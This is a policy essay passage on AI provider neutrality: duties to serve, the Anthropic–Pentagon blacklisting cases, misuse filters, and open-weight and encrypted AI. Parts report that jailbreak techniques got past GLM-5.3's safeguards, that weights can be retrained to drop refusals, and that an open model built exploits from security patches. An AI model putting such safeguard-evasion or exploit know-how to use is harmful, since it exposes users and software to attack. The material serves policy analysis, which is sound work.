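Ramzanali and Rajan write that their rule would have stopped Anthropic from curtailing Windsurf's access. They are probably right, but Anthropic could have argued that a company about to belong to its chief rival was not "similarly situated" to Cursor or GitHub Copilot. The bill lists the provider's own affiliates in detail but never mentions a competitor's. If Congress wants to protect customers in Windsurf's position, it should say that a rival's ownership is not a good enough reason to cut them off.

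### The refusals it would allow

The proposal accepts that providers sometimes have good reasons to refuse or slow down service. Its examples include terrorists, criminal groups, known spammers and floods of traffic meant to overwhelm the system. Under the sample bill, providers could turn away companies controlled by a foreign adversary or named on federal sanctions and security lists. They could also obey warrants and court orders.

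The clause on misuse appears to contain a drafting mistake. Under subsection (d), nothing in the section shall "require" a provider to, among other things, "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Taken literally, this excuses providers from guarding against misuse, although the purpose was clearly to let them do so. The main text of the proposal calls for exceptions for unlawful activity and for misuse that creates fraud or security risks. A court might interpret the clause according to that purpose anyway, but Congress could settle the matter by writing that nothing in the section *prevents* a provider from taking reasonable steps against such activity.

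Even the corrected clause might not cover lawful questions with dangerous answers. A provider that refused to answer them would have to rely on the central rule. It should usually succeed by arguing that a safety policy it applies to everyone is neither unjust nor unreasonable.

A neutrality rule is harder to apply to selective releases. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme to deploy its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. Under the Vanderbilt bill, a security firm left out of such a programme could complain of discrimination in "version availability". Anthropic would then have to show that it had chosen participants for reasons of safety or skill and not simply to favour its commercial partners. This requirement is reasonable, but a long legal dispute could delay a release meant to help people fix security flaws quickly.

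### Does competition already protect customers?

The market shares in *AI Neutrality* come from a December 2025 analysis by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that has invested in Anthropic. Of what businesses spent on access to models, 40 per cent went to Anthropic, 27 per cent to OpenAI, 21 per cent to Google and 8 per cent to Meta. In May 2026 Ramzanali and Wheeler still named the first three as the dominant providers. The exact shares may well have changed since, because they had already changed a great deal from the end of 2023, when OpenAI alone had half the market.

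Critics of regulation see that turnover as evidence that no leader can safely mistreat its customers. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that the market may become a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has market power for a few months and can use that time to gain a lasting advantage. They also fear that one company could keep the lead if models learn to improve themselves.

The Windsurf case supports both sides to some extent. Windsurf had other models to offer, but it lost users before it could replace its supply of Claude. Competition between providers takes months to work, so a cut-off with five days' notice does its damage first. This is a strong argument for requiring longer notice and forbidding cut-offs aimed at a competitor, but a much weaker one for having a regulator examine every discount.

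### A duty to answer every lawful request

Equal treatment of business customers is different from a duty to answer every lawful request from every user, though people often confuse the two. A provider that refuses to explain bomb-making to anyone treats its customers equally, but a duty to answer would require it to explain bomb-making to anyone whose request was lawful.

The essay by vrypan comes close to proposing the broader duty. It compares the leading language models to the telephone network. Telephone companies recovered the enormous cost of their networks by charging for access, but society did not let them decide who could make lawful calls or what services others could build on the lines. The essay argues that model providers should become similarly neutral because people now use models to learn, communicate and write software. Its remedy covers only what customers do with the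 output, but a provider with a telephone company's duties also could not choose which lawful requests to serve.

Some arguments for a duty to answer are stronger than the telephone analogy. One is accountability. Legislatures decide in public what people may not do, and courts can review their decisions. If the three main providers all refuse to discuss a lawful subject, they restrict what people can learn without a vote or any right of appeal. Another is fairness. Anthropic agreed to let American defence agencies use Claude for offensive cyber operations, which its ordinary terms did not allow, but an independent security researcher has no comparable power to negotiate.

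The word "lawful" creates a problem for the duty. Criminal law mostly punishes what people do and intend, and asking a question is rarely a crime in itself. A provider would therefore have to answer until it had reason to believe the user had an illegal purpose. That would give it a reason to learn much more about its users, so a rule meant to make providers behave like carriers could lead them to monitor users more closely.

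A telephone line also carries every conversation equally well, but a model may be good at one lawful task and dangerously bad at another. Its provider therefore needs to be able to say that the model isn't ready for a particular use.

The free speech reasoning in *Moody* is also an obstacle to the broader duty, but a much smaller obstacle to a neutrality rule. Kaplan's reasons for cutting off Windsurf were commercial, and Anthropic would have struggled to present them as an editorial choice about what Claude should say.

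The accountability argument is still good, but it mainly supports making providers publish what they refuse, give reasons and hear appeals. A legislature could require all of that without forcing providers to answer requests they want to refuse.

### The Department of War asks for "all lawful uses"

The US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, is the most powerful customer to demand something like this duty. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputes.

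American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and cyber operations but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits, so it was restricting a customer's use of Claude without monitoring that use.

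In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run such weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the kinds of surveillance AI made possible.

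On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with it. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the company sued in two courts.

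### Two courts, two results

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She struck down the designation under one statute and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also noted that nobody disputed that the department could choose another supplier.

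Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The designation rests on a 2018 statute about the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its operation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority held that this requires no bad motive and depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, objects that the ruling treats open contract terms like sabotage. Judge Karen Henderson made much the same point in dissent.

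Anthropic told the appeals court that it has no remote switch to turn Claude off. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the department cannot use old versions forever, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On free speech, the majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Both courts were deciding whether the government had retaliated against a critic, so their rulings give little guidance on whether a model's refusals are protected speech.

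On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree. In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its information systems, including those its contractors work on. Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling too (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

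The department's best argument is that an army can't depend on a tool whose maker might object during an operation. An official said Anthropic had suggested that the department call for permission if it needed an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

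This is a good reason to buy from somebody else. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made the same point at the appeals hearing. A customer with so many alternatives has a weak claim to compulsory service, and an even weaker claim to punish a supplier that refuses.

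The Vanderbilt bill would not have helped the department, because Anthropic had offered the department looser terms than it gave the public. Only a duty to serve all lawful uses would have helped, and no court has imposed one. Hegseth could have tried to compel service under the Defense Production Act, but he chose the designation instead. The appeals ruling does make refusal expensive. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same designation.

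### A biology firm meets a misuse filter

Suppose a small vaccine company pays for API access to a model. Its scientists ask how changing a protein on a virus would affect immunity. The provider's filter blocks the question because the answer could also help someone make the virus more dangerous. After several more blocked questions, the provider suspends the account.

Under the Vanderbilt bill, the company would need to show that the provider had treated a similarly situated customer better. If the filter blocks the same questions from everyone, the company has no case, however valuable its research. If the provider has exempted a large drug maker, or a biology product of its own, it has to justify the difference. It could reasonably point out that the drug maker has proved its identity, works under strict laboratory safety rules and controls which employees use the model, but not that the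 drug maker is a business partner.

The provider's safest course would be to set up one procedure for exemptions, publish the criteria and let small firms apply on the same terms as large ones. The bill would require the provider to publish its policies on denying service, but not to tell the vaccine company why the filter had blocked a question or to let the company appeal. Congress should add both requirements, because they would help a small firm far more than the right to bring a discrimination claim that might take years.

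The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, had a similar problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its technology partners to adapt the service, but a five-person start-up can't count on the same attention.

A regulator would also have to check whether a provider was filtering a rival more strictly and falsely citing safety as the reason. Comparing how often the filter blocks each customer would require keeping records of what customers ask, and some customers pay not to have those records kept. The regulator could instead send the same made-up questions from several accounts and compare the results.

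If providers had to answer every lawful request, the vaccine company would get an answer at once, but so would anyone else who asked the same question. When the answer could help someone start an epidemic, that risk outweighs the benefit of saving honest scientists from having to apply for access.

### The five answers for AI neutrality

1. **Must the provider serve everyone?** No American law requires it. The Vanderbilt bill would require equal treatment of similarly situated customers, but it would not make a provider answer every request.
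2. **May it read content?** Yes. The bill would stop it from using confidential business information from a customer's app to compete with that app.
3. **Must it read content?** No. The bill neither requires nor forbids misuse filters, though the clause that should protect them needs redrafting.
4. **Must it report what it finds?** The bill adds no duty to report and leaves existing ones alone.
5. **Is it liable for what users do?** The bill doesn't say. A provider that had to restore a customer's access would have no special protection if that customer then caused harm.

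## Open-weight, local and encrypted AI, where no provider can read along

A business that dislikes a provider's filters, prices or monitoring can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may copy, and run it on its own computers. The vaccine company with the blocked questions could do this, but so could someone planning harm. Some services run the model in a data centre but encrypt conversations so that their own staff can't read them. A duty to monitor would be hard to apply in either case.

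### Three arrangements and who sees the text

The developer of a downloaded model learns nothing about the conversation unless the app that runs the model sends data back. Police can still seize the user's computer, as the FBI did with Bradley Heppner's devices, and read whatever it has saved.

Many customers instead rent an open-weight model from a hosting company. Amazon released its first open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers can download it or use it through Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service. An ordinary host's servers can read the prompts customers send, just as OpenAI's can read ChatGPT prompts. If the host is not the developer, the developer doesn't see them. Hosting is a large business. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues put the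 traffic of one host, Fireworks, at more than 40 trillion tokens (small units of text) a day, twice what OpenAI's programming interface had handled at the end of March.

In the third arrangement, the text goes to a company's servers, but the company has built them so that it can't read what they process. Apple's Private Cloud Compute works this way for requests too demanding for an iPhone. Google and WhatsApp have built similar systems. Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, who co-created the encrypted messaging app Signal, offers the same protection for a whole conversation.

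### How a service can answer a prompt its operator can't read

The service still has to decrypt the prompt for the model, and it does so inside a computer that the operator owns but can't look into. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each server's processor. On the kind of hardware Confer uses, the processor runs the AI software in a sealed part of the machine and encrypts the memory there, so an administrator who inspects that memory finds scrambled data. Apple's staff can't log in to its servers remotely, and the servers keep nothing from a request after sending the reply.

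When the server starts, the hardware computes a hash of the loaded software, which would change if the code did. The server also creates a pair of encryption keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which never leaves the sealed hardware, can decrypt it. The hardware then signs a statement, called an attestation, covering both the hash and the public key.

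Before sending anything, the user's phone or browser checks that genuine hardware signed the attestation and that the hash appears in a public log of the company's released software. It sends the prompt only if both checks pass, and encrypts it with the server's public key so that the company's other machines can't read it as they pass it along. The sealed software decrypts the prompt, runs the model, encrypts the reply for the user and discards the text.

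An attestation identifies the program but doesn't prove it is harmless. Somebody has to examine the published software and confirm that it doesn't copy conversations elsewhere. Apple lets outside researchers do this and pays them for finding serious flaws.

Users also have to trust the hardware. In October 2025 academic researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from sealed parts of Intel and AMD servers with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which the company running the data centre has. A dishonest operator might therefore still read prompts, but only by attacking its own machines. That obstacle protects users much better than a promise in a privacy policy. A judge who ordered such a service to preserve its logs, as Judge Wang ordered OpenAI, would get encrypted text at most.

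### What people can download and what they can run

The French company Mistral announced its trillion-parameter Large 4 in early October 2026. In *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, Franzen (2026) reports that Mistral planned to hold back the weights for about three weeks while developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities tested the model. In *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the company published the weights at the end of the month, after further training had improved the model's coding and cyber defence scores.

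Downloading these models is easier than running them. The most compressed version of Ergo is 626 gigabytes, according to TrustList's *Ergo launch*, and a computer needs to hold nearly all of that in fast memory to answer at a useful speed. A good gaming graphics card has 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory. Amazon also tuned Ergo for its own chips, and Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's doubts about how easily others will run it at first. A hospital or a bank could run it, but few people could at home.

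Smaller models fit on home hardware. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, takes about 16 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter. Epoch AI, a research group, scores models on an index that combines many tests. A 35-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, released in February 2026, scored 144.9, about the same as Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model in August 2025, which scored 144.7. The margins of error are wide, and Epoch AI tested a hosted version of Qwen, which may be better than a compressed copy at home. Still, a hobbyist can probably run something close to what a leading company was selling a year or so ago. Some specialised models are small enough for a phone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who use one to diagnose diseased cassava leaves with no signal.

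### Three to seven months behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI had estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January.

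Open-weight models are further behind at hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

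The gap between open-weight and closed models also varies greatly by task. Amazon (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro slightly outscored Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model, on one set of coding problems. On very long tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses, Fable 5.2 scored 72.6 and the best open-weight model, Ergo, scored 20.5. A hosted model is still much better for someone who wants an AI agent to carry out a long project by itself, but it may offer very little advantage to someone who wants a question answered.

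### Do wrongdoers move to models nobody watches?

Critics of monitoring argue that anyone determined to do harm will switch to a model that no company can watch, while ordinary users will stay with ChatGPT or Claude. The companies would then be reading the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong.

Displacement would also make referrals less accurate. If half of the planners on the hypothetical service with 1.2 billion users left for private models, reviewers would refer about 53 planners instead of 107, but they would still refer 1,200 innocent people. The share of correct referrals would fall from 8 per cent to about 4 per cent.

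The argument depends on an unmonitored model being capable of the harm in question, and one already is for some cyberattacks. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 of computing. In tests by the security firm Irregular, the model completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, which was the firm's best result for an openly available model but behind the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

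In tests by Mistral, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 refused 87 per cent of malicious cyber requests, compared with about 97 per cent for Mistral's own Large 4. But *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards most of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the two results are compatible, because a model can refuse plain requests and still comply when someone persists. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing, and the developer can't withdraw their copy.

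None of these tests shows that criminals have switched, but evidence from encrypted phones suggests that organised criminals do. After the authorities broke up Sky Global, which sold encrypted phones, in March 2021, the number of active users of a rival called ANOM quickly grew to about 9,000, roughly triple the earlier figure. But the FBI was secretly running ANOM and reading the messages.

Many other offenders stay on monitored services. Some still send child abuse images through email services that have scanned for them for years. After OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT account, the attacker opened another. Even the state-sponsored spies whom Anthropic caught in September 2025 had used Claude, presumably because it was better at the work than anything they could download.

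These cases show that some dangerous users, including capable ones, stay on monitored services. But they don't settle the matter, because monitoring only reveals the people who stayed. A group that moved to a private model two years ago would not appear in anyone's threat report.

The strength of the argument depends on the harm. A group that wants help with hacking and can wait has a good reason to switch once a downloadable model can do the job, so monitoring a hosted model may delay it by only a few months. Those months can be valuable. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to trusted defenders in April 2026, and Fasano and colleagues report that more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software were found before attackers had access to a similar model. But that head start came from limiting access, which did not require reading the general public's conversations.

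Threats of violence are different because they hardly depend on the model's ability. A person who confides in a chatbot at five in the morning uses the one already on her phone, and an impulsive user is unlikely to install a local model first. The objection that monitoring drives users to local models is therefore weak for such threats. A better objection is that a high share of the people flagged are innocent, which would be true even if nobody switched.

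### Where else could rules apply?

Governments could regulate a model when its developer releases it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It excuses developers from the first two duties if they publish the weights and other basic information under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", whose developers must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

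The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, one of the strongest open-weight models of early 2026, used 5.8 × 10²⁴, a little over half of that. The presumption would therefore not cover it, though the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. Mistral Large 4 is probably above the threshold. Franzen reports that training took roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, which would total about 2 × 10²⁵ operations if each chip performed about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A licence that restricts who may use a model, or for what, can also disqualify the model from the exemption. Mistral and Amazon both chose their own licences instead of a standard open-source one.

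The main advantage of regulating models at release is that conversations stay private. But regulators get only one chance, because nobody can recall the weights if the tests miss something. It also does little to stop foreign developers who ignore the rules, since a file published in one country is soon available in every other. American politicians debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. A ban would have taken a private option away from hospitals and law firms without binding the Chinese companies that make the strongest open-weight models.

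Hosting companies are easier to regulate. Curl and Rozenshtein discuss rules that would make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers who rent large amounts of computing power. Cloud companies already measure each customer's use for billing and can cut one off immediately, and the largest are American. But customers may move to less regulated countries, close tracking could expose trade secrets, and officials could use the rules to cut off companies they dislike.

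These proposals are mainly about training advanced models. Answering a dangerous question takes very little computing, so a threshold low enough to catch it would cover nearly every customer. A more modest duty would suit hosts better. They could verify business customers, act on specific complaints and keep safeguards on the most capable models, without having to read everything. Since the same weights are available for download, even this would mostly catch people who lack the hardware or skill to run the model themselves.

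A rule could also apply to the user's device. Researchers have proposed building reporting mechanisms into AI chips so that regulators could detect large training runs. Using such a mechanism to inspect prompts would be client-side scanning of people's private notes and questions. It would reduce privacy far more than any of the other rules, and people could avoid it by using older chips. Curl and Rozenshtein also warn that restrictions on chips would apply equally to medical research and weapons work.

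The last possibility is to regulate a physical step that a model can't perform for its user. Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus may need to order DNA, and many DNA suppliers already compare orders with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. This works whichever model the person used, and it doesn't require reading any conversations. But screening costs money and delays honest laboratories, and buyers can go to suppliers that don't screen. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft and several partners also reported that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. An update then caught most, but not all, of the redesigned versions.

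Where such a step exists, it is a better place for a compulsory check than the conversation. Hacking has no such step, but software makers can achieve something similar by getting fixes to users faster, which would have stopped the Firefox attacks regardless of which model was behind them.

### The developer as an equipment maker

Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold a device that connected two-way radios to the telephone network by passing sound through a telephone handset placed in its cradle. AT&T's tariff barred customers from attaching equipment that the telephone company had not supplied. In its 1968 *Carterfone* decision, the FCC struck down that rule as unreasonable because the device met a need and did not harm the network. Telephone companies could still propose standards to prevent real harm.

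Lawrence credits *Carterfone* and the decisions that followed with opening the way to the answering machine, the fax machine and the computer modem. The number of firms in the equipment industry nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972. He concludes that where a company controls access to a model, standard interfaces might help outside developers compete.

A company that publishes open weights is more usefully compared to Carter himself. He sold a device and took no part in the calls people made with it. He had no duty to serve everyone, and he could not listen to calls or disconnect a customer who misused the device. The publisher is in nearly the same position. It is much more like an equipment maker than a carrier, and it can't monitor content because it never receives any.

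*Carterfone* decided what AT&T had to allow, but it did not give equipment makers immunity for harm their products caused. An open-weight developer could likewise face a product liability claim if its model was defective when released. A court would also have to consider any changes the user had made to it. A manufacturer usually has a good defence if someone removed a safety guard. That defence is weaker if the manufacturer could have foreseen the removal, and every developer knows that some users will remove a model's refusals.

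In the 1970s the FCC let makers register equipment that met technical standards, so customers could plug it in without the telephone company's approval. Testing a model before release follows the same idea, and Mistral's three-week trial was a voluntary version. But models can give their users expert advice, which answering machines could not, and this is harder to test. An engineer can measure whether a telephone sends too much voltage down the line, but there is no comparably simple test of whether a model can give users too much information about viruses.

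### Would a duty to monitor ban unreadable services?

A law requiring staff to review flagged conversations would effectively ban services like Confer, because the company would have to rebuild its system so that employees could read what users write. Other duties would require less drastic changes. A classifier could run next to the model inside the sealed hardware and stop a reply or display a helpline number without reporting the conversation to anyone. In principle, that would satisfy the rule in Canada's C-34 that a chatbot must interrupt a user who expresses suicidal thoughts. If the operator published the software, outside experts could check what the classifier did.

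Reporting is harder, because the sealed software would have to send flagged text to somebody outside. Most conversations would stay private, but a government could later demand that the classifier look for other subjects, which is also the main objection to client-side scanning. Users could at least find out that the software had changed, if somebody was checking the public log.

A duty that begins only when a company knows about something, such as the American duty to report child abuse material, would leave services lawful even if their providers cannot read users' content. CALEA likewise does not require telephone carriers to decrypt a message if they lack the means. But companies could adopt sealed hardware partly to avoid learning anything that would trigger the duty, and the police would lose some reports that now lead them to offenders.

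Providers would still be unable to read conversations with downloaded models, whatever the law required of hosted ones. Banning encrypted services would therefore take privacy mainly from people who lack the money or technical skill to run a good model themselves. That is a strong reason to limit any compulsory inspection to what software can do inside the sealed hardware that runs these services.

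### The five answers for open-weight, local and encrypted AI

1. **Must the provider serve everyone?** No. But once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't cut off anyone who has a copy. Hosting companies and encrypted services can refuse customers.
2. **May it read content?** The developer of a downloaded model receives nothing to read. A hosting company generally may, within its contracts and privacy law. The operator of an encrypted service has built it so that it can't.
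3. **Must it read content?** No general duty exists in the United States or the EU. With a downloaded model, no company would be in a position to comply with one.
4. **Must it report what it finds?** American hosting companies that fall under section 2258A must report apparent child sexual exploitation once they know of it. Developers of downloaded models and operators of encrypted services will rarely know of any.
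5. **Is it liable for what users do?** The law is unsettled. An open-weight developer may be liable for a defective product, but a claim is harder to win if the user removed the safeguards.
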